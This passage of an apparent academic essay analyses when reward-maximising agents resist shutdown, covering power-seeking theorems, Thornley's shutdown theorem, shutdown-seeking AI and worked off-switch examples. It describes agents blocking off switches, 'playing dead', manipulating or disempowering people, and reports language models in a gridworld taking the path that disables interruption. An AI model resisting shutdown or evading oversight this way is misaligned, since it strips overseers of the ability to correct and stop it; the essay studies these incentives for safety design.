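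When several actions are optimal, the known reward function determines which ones they are, and the search's tie-breaking rule selects among them. The code sets that rule, which doesn't depend on how many permutations of the reward function favor each action.

Thorstad writes that if the rewards are known, the optimal actions are known too. The rewards, dynamics and discount rate do determine the optimal actions, but someone still has to compute them. A later section covers the designer who has not done so. For the designer who has, Thorstad's conclusion follows. In the eight-state graph, shutting down is optimal for Thorstad's reward function with probability 1, and the 1,210 arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown do not lower that probability.

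### Is a safe reward function a lucky one?

The argument concerns what this agent will do, but Thorstad considers a reply about what similar agents would have done. According to this reply, an agent with shutdown-seeking values could easily have ended up with a permutation of them, and most of those permutations favour avoiding shutdown. On this view, the agent was lucky, and if people build many agents this way, many of the others will resist being switched off.

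Thorstad answers with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who enjoys robbery, but it is implausible that a different upbringing could easily have given him those values. If blackmail and murder are added as options and all four values differ, a crime has the highest value in three-quarters of the permutations instead of half, yet his chance of becoming a criminal has hardly changed. The proportion of permutations that favour a behaviour is therefore not the probability of that behaviour, since the proportion can grow while the probability stays the same.

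The example is convincing about people, but Thorstad's explanation does not apply to every designed agent. He relies on the agent's capacity for moral learning and on a reasonable choice of training environments. A planning agent with a handwritten reward function may have no such capacity, so the person who writes and checks the code has to make sure the reward function is not one of the bad permutations.

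In the 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that the theorems don't account for designers. They show that a desirable reward function has many undesirable permutations, but we want to know which function people are likely to write. Turner and colleagues concede much of this in their caveats about counting, but they add that members of an orbit without bad power-seeking incentives "may be hard to specify".

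Both sides agree that counting permutations does not estimate probabilities. They disagree about how often human error would lead to a function that favours seeking power, and the theorems contain no model of human error. The eight-state graph shows how much the answer depends on which errors we consider. Suppose Thorstad's function is the intended one, and the designer makes one of the following kinds of mistake.

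| Possible mistake | Functions or swaps | Shutting down strictly best | Avoiding it strictly best | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrangement of the eight rewards | 1,680 | 321 | 1,210 | 149 |
| Mixing up the values of four categories: Shutdown, L1 and L2, R1 and R2, the rest | 24 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Swapping the rewards of two states | 28 | 21 | 7 | 0 |

(The first two rows include the intended function, and five of the 28 swaps exchange equal rewards, which changes nothing.) If a slip swaps two entries in a table, and every pair is equally likely, shutting down remains optimal three times out of four, because only the seven swaps that involve Shutdown are harmful. Real reward code usually computes rewards from a few features of the situation. If the code here similarly computes them from categories, shutting down remains optimal in a third of cases. The figure falls to 19% only if all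 rearrangements are equally likely, and it is hard to think of a programming error that shuffles eight numbers completely.

Other mistakes are worse than this table suggests because they produce reward functions outside the orbit, which contains only permutations of the intended function. A sign error changes Thorstad's rewards to −3, −2, −1 and 0, which makes Shutdown the worst place to stay. This could happen in a system like LeCun's, where the designer writes costs that another part of the program might treat as rewards. If the designer forgets to give Shutdown a reward and it defaults to 0, avoiding Shutdown is also strictly best.

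Even when a safe reward function has simple code, the dangerous version is never much more complicated, because a few extra lines that swap the rewards of two states turn any program for the original function into a program for the permuted one. However, people don't tend to add those particular lines by accident.

I think Turner and colleagues' warning applies more to the work of specifying a reward than to any finished function. If good reward functions are hard to find, we have reason to doubt a designer who claims to have one and to ask for the calculation. Once the calculation has been done on the code that will run, the difficulty of the search no longer matters, because identical reward functions have the same optimal policies however they were found.

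### The vase

The gap between most reward functions and a particular one caused a long online dispute about the theorems, centred on the example of the robot and the vase. An early version of the paper suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase. A critic replied that a reward function that does not mention the vase gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking it. The critic also proposed a permutation that swaps every state in which the vase is intact with the matching state in which it is broken. This turns each function that favours preserving the vase into one that favours breaking it and leaves the indifferent ones as they are, so functions that favour preservation cannot be a majority.

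Turner answered that the robot can do strictly more while the vase is intact, including breaking it later. He then narrowed the claim to say that most optimal agents will not break the vase immediately, though they might eventually. The paper's sentence now includes the word "immediately". The critic thought the same swap also defeated the narrower claim. Turner objected that one can't simply exchange two sets of states when the claim has to hold at every discount rate, and the two did not agree.

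Suppose a robot starts at a door and can either drive straight through a vase, to a state B where it is broken, or go round it, to a state I where it is intact. From state I the robot can stay or break the vase and move to B, and from B it can only stay. Going round is better if state I has the higher reward, and driving through is better if B does. Swapping the two rewards reverses the choice, so every orbit splits evenly. Proposition 6.9 applies to this model and is true, because an even split satisfies ≥most, but no majority of reward functions favours preserving the vase. Going round also gives the robot the option of breaking the vase later, but that option is never the single best one.

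In a modified example, the robot can also carry the intact vase to a second spot, I2, and stay there. If the rewards at I, I2 and B all differ, a sufficiently farsighted robot drives through the vase only when B has the highest reward. That happens in a third of the arrangements, so those that favor not breaking the vase immediately outnumber the rest two to one. The critic's swap no longer works because I2 has no broken counterpart. Extra options produce a strict majority only when at least one of them is sometimes the single best choice.

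Neither count determines what a delivery robot will do if its reward function gives 1 for every step it spends on the far side of the room and has no term for the vase. If both routes take one step, they are equally good. If going round takes two steps, driving through has a value of γ/(1 − γ) and going round has a value of γ²/(1 − γ), so the optimal robot breaks the vase at every discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1. A designer who expected the vase to survive because of the reassuring general tendency would make the same mistake as one who feared that Thorstad's agent would resist shutdown.

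### Uses before and during the design

The theorem is more useful before the designer has chosen a reward function, because it requires only the states and the possible moves. In the eight-state graph, it shows that the agent can stay in at least three places other than Shutdown, and that rewards chosen without regard to Shutdown will usually favour one of them. Thorstad remarks that results which assume so little about designers teach us at most that designing an agent requires some judgement. That lesson is modest, but the designer can still act on it at this stage, and the theorem also indicates where judgement is needed.

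The designer should compare Shutdown with the other states where the agent can stay, since the proof swaps their rewards with Shutdown's. In the eight-state graph, these are L1, R1 and R2. The designer should also consider alternating between L1 and L2, which can earn more reward than staying in one place. The rewards at Start, L0 and R0 never affect the long-run average, because the agent visits each of those states at most once, but they can change what a discounted agent does. In larger environments, the designer should likewise look at the states an agent could stay in or cycle through indefinitely, and at the irreversible moves that cut it off from them.

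The comparison also shows how far the rewards could be off without changing the result. In Thorstad's function, the reward at Shutdown is 3, and the average reward is 2 in the left room and 1 in the right. Shutting down would still be average-optimal if Shutdown's reward fell to just above 2, or if the best average elsewhere rose to just below 3. The reward for Shutdown deserves the most careful tests, including a test that the program keeps giving it after the agent has shut down.

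## What it means for a particular reward to favour gaining power

For a single known reward function, Turner and colleagues' POWER measure shows only how well the agent can achieve that one goal. To tell whether the function favours gaining power, the designer has to compare a situation where the agent has more power with one where it has less.

The designer can test whether the agent gets more reward by avoiding shutdown than by accepting it, calculate how much value the agent would lose without a particular resource or option, or check whether the agent can raise its reward by influencing a particular part of the world, such as its off switch. These tests can give different results for the same agent.

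### The shutdown incentive

The shutdown incentive is the best value the agent can attain by avoiding shutdown, minus the value of accepting shutdown. An optimal agent avoids shutdown when this incentive is positive and accepts it when the incentive is negative.

Suppose that in the eight-state graph Shutdown pays 1 per step, R1 pays 1.2 and every other state pays 0. An agent that shuts down collects 1 at every step from the first onwards, for a value of γ/(1 − γ). An agent that avoids shutdown does best by going right and staying at R1, where it collects 1.2 from the second step onwards, for a value of 1.2γ²/(1 − γ). Therefore

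shutdown incentive = γ(1.2γ − 1)/(1 − γ)

which is positive only when γ is above 5/6.

| Discount rate γ | Value of shutting down | Value of going to R1 | Shutdown incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.84 | −0.16 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 117.61 | 18.61 |

The optimal action changes with the discount rate, as in the earlier choice between L0 and R1. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) points out that a known objective that reflects our values badly may still encourage shutdown, for example by discounting the future heavily.

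Whether avoiding shutdown is better depends on the environment's layout as well as the discount rate. If the agent could move from Start straight to R1, avoiding shutdown would be better at every γ between 0 and 1. If it had to cross five empty states first instead of one, avoiding shutdown would be better only for γ above about 0.964.

Even a tiny change to the environment can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the designer has overlooked a standby mode that the agent can enter from Start and leave at any time, and the code gives this mode a reward of 1.001 per step because it closely resembles shutdown. At γ = 0.8, standby is worth 4.004 and Shutdown is worth 4, so the optimal agent enters standby instead of shutting down. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". They prove that if every policy within some margin of optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average, then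 in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within half that margin does so in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it does not play dead. Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down.

### Losing a resource or an option

Another approach is to remove something the agent could use and calculate how far the best attainable value falls. In the example above, at γ = 0.9, closing the right room lowers the value of Start from 9.72 to 9, a loss of 0.72, which equals the shutdown incentive. At γ = 0.8, closing the room doesn't lower the value, because the agent would shut down anyway. In general, removing every way of avoiding shutdown lowers the value by the shutdown incentive if that is positive, and by zero otherwise. The loss is never negative, because an agent that understands its environment can ignore unhelpful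 options.

This measure also covers resources unrelated to shutdown, such as money or information. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an observation material if losing it would lower the highest expected utility the agent can attain. The paper also discusses the value of control, which is positive if the agent could attain higher expected utility by choosing how some variable responds to its causes.

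A designer who tests resources one at a time might wrongly conclude that the agent has no reason to keep any of them, because one resource can substitute for another. If R1 and R2 both gave a reward of 1.2, losing access to either one would not lower the return the agent could get, but losing both would lower it by 0.72 at γ = 0.9.

The size of a loss is the most reward that an optimal agent would give up to prevent it. However, the agent may have no way to prevent it.

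### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive takes the agent's influence into account. They define it with a causal influence diagram, which shows a decision problem as a network of variables. One node is the agent's decision, one or more are its utility (here, its total reward), and the rest are other features of the world. An arrow from A to B means A directly affects B. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before choosing.

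The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if changing X is one of the ways in which its decision affects its utility. To test for this, Everitt and colleagues separate the decision's effect on X from its other effects. They give X the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. The incentive is present if, for every optimal policy,

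E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is utility and E is its expected value given what the agent has observed.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to utility. "Admits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, so a path shows only that the incentive is possible. If there is no such path, the incentive can't exist, because either the agent can't change X or changing X doesn't affect its utility.

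Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence those opinions. The system might, for instance, stir up strong emotions because emotional users click more predictably. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, so the system could benefit from setting them if it could. But no arrow leads from the system's decision to the original opinions, so they have value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

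The designers could remove the incentive by instead rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. The user's later opinions would then not affect the reward. This works only if the model's predictions leave out the influence of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

The method does not measure how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know the causal relationships before drawing the diagram. It also does not capture side effects. The delivery robot discussed earlier has no instrumental control incentive on the vase, but still breaks it.

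We can also apply the rule to an off switch. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, describes shutdown as a chain of five variables: the agent's first decision, a person's request, the agent's second decision about whether to obey, the shutdown itself, and the person's utility. Suppose we replace the person's utility with the agent's reward and fix how the agent will respond to a request. The first decision then affects the reward through the request, so the diagram admits an incentive to control what the person asks for. Carey and Everitt count the system as shut down only if any subagents it created have shut down too.

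### A robot that could block its off switch

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing a job and 0 if someone switches it off first. A person will press the off switch with probability 1/2 unless the robot blocks it, and blocking it reduces the robot's reward by 6. The robot's expected reward is 1/2 × 10 = 5 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 6 = 4 if it blocks the switch, so this reward favours leaving the switch alone.

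| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown incentive | Blocking the switch (4) against leaving it alone (5) | −1 |
| Loss without the ability to block | 5 before, 5 after | 0 |
| Loss without mains power | 5 before, 0 after | 5 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the switch | 10 if the switch were blocked at no cost, against 5 | Present |
| Instrumental control incentive on the mains power | The robot's decision does not affect the supply | Absent |

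The optimal robot leaves the switch alone, although it has an instrumental control incentive on it. This incentive is defined by changing only the state of the switch and keeping the other effects of the robot's actual decision, so it leaves out what the robot would lose by blocking the switch. The reverse is true of mains power. The robot has no such incentive on it, because it can do nothing to secure it, but it would lose a great deal without it.

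If blocking reduced the robot's reward by 3 instead of 6, the robot would get 7 by blocking. The shutdown incentive and the loss from being unable to block would both rise to 2. The optimal robot would now block its switch, even though the diagram would have the same arrows.

The shutdown incentive is therefore the right measure for predicting what the robot will do about its switch. The diagram is more useful earlier, when the designer doesn't yet know the numbers and wants to find out which variables to check, or how to change the reward to remove a dangerous path.

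### Adding a constant

Designers often give an agent a small penalty at each step so that it finishes quickly. The penalty is the same wherever the agent is working, but its size can determine whether the agent shuts down immediately. Suppose a reward of 1 is five steps away, each step has a penalty of c, shutdown gives 0, and the agent does not discount. The agent can shut down now, or collect the reward and then shut down. Continuing gives a total of 1 − 5c, so the agent continues only when c is below 0.2. With a discount rate of 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.16.

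Subtracting c from the reward of every state, including Shutdown, would not change which policy is optimal, because every policy's discounted value would fall by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). The penalty affects the decision because it stops when the agent shuts down.

A bonus has the opposite effect. Suppose each step earns 0.01, and the run ends when the agent takes the prize or after 1,000 steps. Going straight to the prize earns a total of 1.05. The agent earns the most, a total of 11, by wandering until the last step and then taking the prize.

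Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the same effect in an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always maximises expected reward. After each action, this agent normally receives an observation and a reward. It dies if nothing arrives, because it then has no input for choosing another action. Martin and colleagues proved that, for this agent, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. The zero follows from the absence of further rewards, so nobody has to write it into the reward function.

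If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that the range changes from 0 to 1 to −1 to 0, therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, even though the rewards for living keep the same order and spacing.

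Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. Gunter and colleagues add that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of working.

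Whether a reward favours gaining power depends on the agent's beliefs too. Martin and colleagues also considered AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run and that learns about its environment from experience. AIXI never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk. Its estimate of the danger on the path it takes approaches zero, whatever the true danger is. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore disagree about whether an action is likely to end in shutdown, and so choose differently.

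### Thornley's shutdown theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks when an agent would interfere with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. These actions change only the chance of a press, and have no effect on what would happen after a press or without one. Thornley assumes six conditions:

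- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options are available.
- The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this prediction to evaluate its present actions.
- The agent does not care whether it tried to manipulate the button, as long as everything else is the same.
- Moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
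- If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to cause or prevent the press, depending on whether it prefers the future it predicts after a press or without one.

For a planning agent that maximises expected discounted reward, this takes one line of algebra. Let U be the value of the future in which the button remains unpressed and P the value of the future in which someone presses it. Then

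value of preventing − value of leaving alone = (g − f)(U − P)

Since g is larger than f, the sign depends only on whether U is larger than P. If such an agent searches correctly and looks ahead at least one step, it meets every condition except possibly indifference to manipulation. It also meets that condition if the reward code's output does not depend on the manipulation attempt itself.

In practice, interfering with a button usually takes time or energy. If the agent loses k in value by interfering, it prevents the press only when (g − f)(U − P) is greater than k. The robot with the switch has U − P = 10, g = 1/2 and f = 0, so it will block its switch whenever k is less than 5. Thornley doubts that such losses will reliably deter agents, because an agent has to be patient to be useful, and patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown. In his example, an agent that discovers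 facts would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. If it values continuing to run without finding anything no more than shutting down, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. With ordinary discounting, the agent has this preference for any γ above about 0.495.

Thornley shows why it is hard in general for the designer to make U and P equal, so that the agent has no reason to interfere either way. Suppose an agent can find from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and for each length of life it prefers finding more facts to finding fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and consistent, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of those pairs. A reward function that gives every future a number always produces complete preferences,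 so the agent is indifferent between two futures only if their numbers are exactly equal.

The designer could also add a penalty for manipulating the button, which breaks the condition that the agent doesn't care about the attempt. Thornley doubts that training can reliably instil such an aversion, because we could not tell whether it was strong enough or covered every kind of manipulation. If the penalty is instead a fixed number in a planning agent's reward code, like the earlier guardrail of 10 points, it would have to exceed (g − f)(U − P) in every situation the agent may encounter, and a sufficiently valuable opportunity would outweigh it. Thorstad calls a similar problem "rapid swamping", in which an agent could value some goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

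Writing code that detects every kind of manipulation may be harder than choosing the size of the penalty. Thornley's list includes misleading arguments, promises, threats, decoy buttons, and getting other agents to block the button.

### A shutdown request as evidence

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's setting leaves out the moment when someone asks the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but he drops it when asked. An artificial agent's preferences might likewise change after a request. People's desire to stop the agent suggests that continuing could have catastrophic results, and many agents that learn this would then prefer to shut down.

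Suppose a robot's reward function gives 10 for finishing the job, 0 for shutting down and −100 for a serious accident that prevents it from finishing. If the robot initially puts the chance of an accident at 1%, carrying on has an expected reward of 8.9. If a request to stop raises its estimate to 20%, the expected reward falls to −12, and the robot will shut down. Thornley's theorem still holds, but the robot now prefers the future in which someone presses the button, so it has a reason to cause the press rather than prevent it. Thorstad does not regard this as a fault when continuing would lead to catastrophe.

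The reply works only if the reward function depends on whatever the person is worried about. If the robot gets 10 for finishing the job whether or not there is an accident, the request doesn't change the value of carrying on. Thorstad compares the idea to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to serve a person's goals without being certain what they are, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. An agent that is certain of its own reward function can use a request to learn about the state of the world, but not to learn that its goals are wrong.

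Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it. Defenders of the theorem could reply that future agents might be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, but Thorstad asks them to state and defend that assumption. When the reward function is known, there is less need to argue about agents in general, because the designer can check whether the code penalises the accident or the disobedience, and whether the penalty is large enough to change the agent's decision.

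### A reward for shutting down

If an agent resists shutdown because it values continuing to run, a designer might try rewarding shutdown instead. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would get useful work from such an agent by putting obstacles between it and its goal. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and give the agent access in return for completing tasks. If the agent gained the dangerous ability to break the lock's code, it would use it to open the safe and shut itself down.

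Suppose Shutdown gives a reward of 1 per step and every other state gives 0. Whenever the agent can shut down immediately, delaying by even one step reduces its discounted return by γ, so the shutdown incentive is negative at any discount rate between 0 and 1. But the agent may value power as a means of reaching Shutdown. If completing the tasks would get it there in 20 steps and breaking the code would get it there in two, then at γ = 0.9 these routes are worth about 1.2 and 8.1, so losing the ability to break the code would reduce the agent's return by about 6.9.

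In the diagram, the agent can also have an incentive to control people, because their decisions affect whether it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised earlier. For example, an agent meant to produce cute pictures of animals might produce disturbing ones to make people turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers could then shut it down, improve its environment and try again. They also suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which would delay the agent's reward while leaving it too little computing power to manipulate anyone. Their reply is less persuasive if an agent's first attempt at manipulation could do irreversible harm.

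The agent might have a reason to disempower people before trying to shut down, if it expected them to block further attempts after a failed one. Goldstein and Robinson answer that an attempt to disempower people could also fail, so trying to shut down directly would be more reliable. People who noticed what was happening could also let the agent shut down.

Whether this answer holds depends on the chances of success, the delay and the discount factor γ. Suppose an immediate attempt to shut down has a 90% chance of success. Taking control first would take ten steps and succeed 95% of the time, and would raise the chance of then shutting down to 99%. This gives an overall chance of about 94%, but the reward arrives ten steps later, so the agent does better by taking control first only if γ is above about 0.996. If taking control succeeded only 80% of the time, it would be the worse plan for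 every γ. A reward for shutting down removes the usual reason to stay on, but a patient and capable enough agent could still gain power to make shutdown more likely.

Small differences in what the code rewards can give the agent further reasons to gain power. An agent rewarded for pressing the button, whether or not it then shuts down, has an incentive to disable the button and keep pressing it. One that seeks only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson also consider an agent that regards all its copies as itself, and so might try to destroy the world to ensure that none survives. Even an agent with exactly the goal its designers intended may resist their attempts to remove that goal, because without it the agent would be less likely to shut down.

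## Computing the incentive when the environment is fully specified

The shutdown incentive is the difference between two values, and in the examples so far we could find both by comparing a few plans by hand. If a designer has a complete list of states, moves, probabilities and rewards, a computer can compare every plan using methods decades older than the power-seeking theorems.

### A robot at a checkpoint

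A warehouse robot receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and -1 for each step. The direct route takes six steps. At the end of the third step, the robot passes a checkpoint, where there is a 50% chance that a supervisor switches it off permanently. A button next to the start disables the off switch. Stepping onto the button and back adds two steps, for a total of eight. The robot does not discount future rewards, and it gains and loses nothing once it is off.

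- Direct route: 0.5 × (50 − 6) + 0.5 × (−3) = 20.5
- Disabling the switch first: 50 − 8 = 42

The shutdown incentive at the start is therefore 21.5, and an optimal robot disables its switch. If the chance of a stop is p instead of 50%, the direct route is worth 44 − 47p. The direct route is better than disabling the switch only when p is below 2/47, or about 4.3%.

The robot could also set off down the direct route and turn back. To cover every such plan, we need a list of states. Each state must include both the robot's position and whether the switch is disabled, because what can happen from a given position depends on the switch.

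| State | Where the robot can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Button or H1 |
| H1 | Start or H2 |
| H2 | H1, or through the checkpoint (C3 or Off, each with probability 1/2) |
| Button | D0 |
| D0, D1, D2 (Start, H1 and H2 with the switch disabled) | The next in order, then C3 |
| C3, C2, C1 (beyond the checkpoint) | The next in order, then Goal |

Goal and Off are terminal, which makes twelve states in all.

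### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess for the value of every state, usually 0, and then updates all the guesses in repeated sweeps. In each sweep,

new estimate for s = max over actions of [reward for the step + γ × average old estimate of the next state]

with γ = 1 here. The next table shows the estimates for five of the states after selected sweeps.

| Sweep | C3 | H2 | H1 | Button | Start |
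|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | 47 | 22.5 | −3 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 47 | 22.5 | 21.5 | −6 | 20.5 |
| 7 | 47 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 43 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 47 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 43 | 42 |
| 10 | 47 | 40 | 41 | 43 | 42 |

Information about the goal spreads backwards one step per sweep. It reaches Start along the direct route in the sixth sweep and through the button in the eighth. The eleventh sweep changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. The optimal action in each state is the one that achieves the maximum, which at Start is the move to Button.

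The estimate after k sweeps is the most the robot can collect in k steps. So a robot that plans seven steps ahead takes the direct route and leaves the switch alone, but one that plans eight steps ahead disables it. The direct route is also better when the discount factor is below about 0.75, because it reaches the goal sooner.

We find the shutdown incentive in every state by solving the problem twice, once without the button and once without the checkpoint move at H2. The first solution gives the value of accepting the risk of shutdown. In the second, the robot can get through only with its switch disabled, so the solution gives the value of avoiding that risk.

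| State | Accepting | Disabling | Shutdown incentive | Disabling pays if the chance of a stop is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.5 | 42 | 21.5 | 4.3% |
| H1 | 21.5 | 41 | 19.5 | 8.5% |
| H2 | 22.5 | 40 | 17.5 | 12.8% |

The last column matters for testing. If the chance of a stop is 10%, a robot placed at H2 walks through the checkpoint, but one placed at Start disables its switch. A designer who tested only from H2 would wrongly conclude that this reward function is safe.

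### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the same values without sweeps. It treats each state's value v(s) as an unknown and requires it to be at least as large as what each action yields. For Start and H2 the constraints are:

- v(Start) ≥ v(Button) − 1 and v(Start) ≥ v(H1) − 1
- v(H2) ≥ v(H1) − 1 and v(H2) ≥ ½ v(C3) − 1

The solution is the set of values with the smallest sum that satisfies every constraint. An action is optimal if its constraint holds with equality, so moving to Button is optimal (42 = 43 − 1).

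According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), linear programming gives exact answers in polynomial time but often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states. Value iteration is quick when the agent discounts heavily and slows down as the discount factor γ approaches 1. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives a worst-case number of sweeps proportional to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)).

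### Ties and near-ties

If the chance of a stop is exactly 2/47, both routes are worth 42, so both are optimal. A solver still returns a single policy, and which one may depend on the order in which the code lists the actions. A designer who looks only at that policy could see the robot accept shutdown and miss an equally good policy in which it does not, so the check should cover every optimal policy.

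The calculation should also cover policies that are slightly worse than optimal, because real planners stop early, round numbers and rely on approximations. If the chance of a shutdown is 3%, the direct route is worth 42.59 and the shutdown incentive is −0.59. An optimal robot leaves the switch alone, but a robot that accepts any plan within 1 point of the best may disable it.

If a robot chooses at random and disables the switch with probability q, it loses at least 0.59q on average. A policy that loses at most ε therefore disables the switch with probability at most ε/0.59, which is 17% for ε = 0.1. In general, the larger the loss from avoiding shutdown, the less often a nearly optimal agent can avoid it.

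The designer has to choose ε to suit the planner, and small errors in estimated values can lead to much larger losses. If a planner's estimates are off by at most e and it always picks the action that looks best, it can lose as much as 2γe/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and estimates accurate to within 0.01, the loss can be almost 2 points.

### Which rewards leave the switch alone

So far the rewards have been fixed. We can also ask which rewards would lead the robot to leave its switch alone. Let g be the reward for the goal and c the cost of a step. Let u be a payment the robot receives if the supervisor stops it, and b a penalty for pressing the button. With a 50% chance of a stop, the direct route is better when

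½(g − u) < 3.5c + b

The original rewards (g = 50, c = 1, u = 0, b = 0) fail this test, since 25 is more than 3.5. The designer can make them pass by changing any one of the four numbers.

| Change | Value needed | Worth of the direct route at that value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the robot when the supervisor stops it | u above 43 | 42 |
| Penalise pressing the button | b above 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Lower the reward for the goal | g below 7 | −1 |
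| Raise the cost of a step | c above 7.14 | −7.14 |

The last two repairs work only because the robot has to leave its starting point. If these rewards let it stay there without a penalty, it would, and it would be safe but never do its task.

The payment u also has an upper limit. A robot that gets through the checkpoint can still expect 47. If u is between 43 and 47, the robot would rather get through, but removing the risk isn't worth two extra steps. If u is above 47, it would rather have the supervisor stop it, and would look for ways to make that happen. This agrees with the earlier formula for Thornley's button, under which the robot interferes here only if ½(47 − u) > 2.

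The same approach works in any MDP. Because a plan's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, comparing two plans gives a linear inequality. If the designer specifies what the agent should do in every state, it is enough to check that no single change of action in any state would help, rather than compare that policy with every other one. With 1,000 states and four actions in each, this takes 3,000 linear inequalities. If several policies would be acceptable, each has its own set of inequalities. A reward function is then safe if it satisfies every inequality for at least one of these policies and no unsafe policy ties with that one.

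The inequalities also give the safety margin. Suppose the designer sets u to 45, which makes the shutdown incentive −1. The robot still leaves the switch alone if the reward for the goal rises to just under 52, or if u falls to just above 43. If g, c and u are all wrong, the robot still leaves the switch alone as long as each error is below 1/4.5, or about 0.22, where 4.5 is the sum of the three weights in the inequality (0.5, 0.5 and 3.5).

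If no state's reward is off by more than δ, a discounted agent's value for any plan changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). The ranking of two plans therefore stays the same if their values differ by more than 2δ/(1 − γ). With a difference of 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards must be accurate to within 0.005 for the bound to guarantee the ranking. For a known reward function, this margin is a better guide than the share of its permutations that favour avoiding shutdown.

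### The off-switch gridworld

The robot example simplifies a task that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed in *AI Safety Gridworlds* to test learning agents. In their version, an agent walks through a warehouse to a goal worth 50 and loses 1 per step. A narrow corridor contains a tile that interrupts the agent with probability 1/2 and holds it there until the episode ends. Stepping on a button disables the interruption but makes the path longer. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that ignores the button, so their hidden performance score counts reward only from episodes without an interruption.

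*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives a length of 8 steps for the direct path and 12 for the path over the button. The direct path returns 42 if the agent isn't interrupted, and the path over the button returns 38. An interrupted agent loses 1 per step until the 100-step limit, for a return of −100. The expected return of the direct path is therefore 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100 = −29, and the shutdown incentive is 38 − (−29) = 67. The direct path would have the higher expected return only if the chance of an interruption were below 4/142, or about 2.8%.

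Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, as the calculation predicts for an optimal agent. Rainbow learned to ignore interruptions, because it updates its estimate for the action on record and assumes that it will act optimally from then on. When an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, left, with the move up, the code recorded "up". The bad outcome did not lower Rainbow's estimate for going left, so Rainbow in effect valued the corridor as if interruptions never happened. Without interruptions, the direct path is better, by 42 to 38. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to make a small change to their code, which would otherwise have recorded the move the agent had proposed.

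Both algorithms had the same reward function, which anyone could read. The calculation predicts how an agent would behave if it maximised this reward in the true environment, and Rainbow did not learn to do that.

Gallego gave language models the grid and its mechanics without mentioning any safety objective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step path that crosses the button under all three baseline methods, including one in which it reflected on its rewards between rounds. When it also received a one-bit warning each time it stepped on the button, it wrote itself a rule to avoid the button and took the 8-step path. Gemini 3 Flash rarely pressed the button, but its median scores of 13 or 14 suggest that it often failed to reach the goal.

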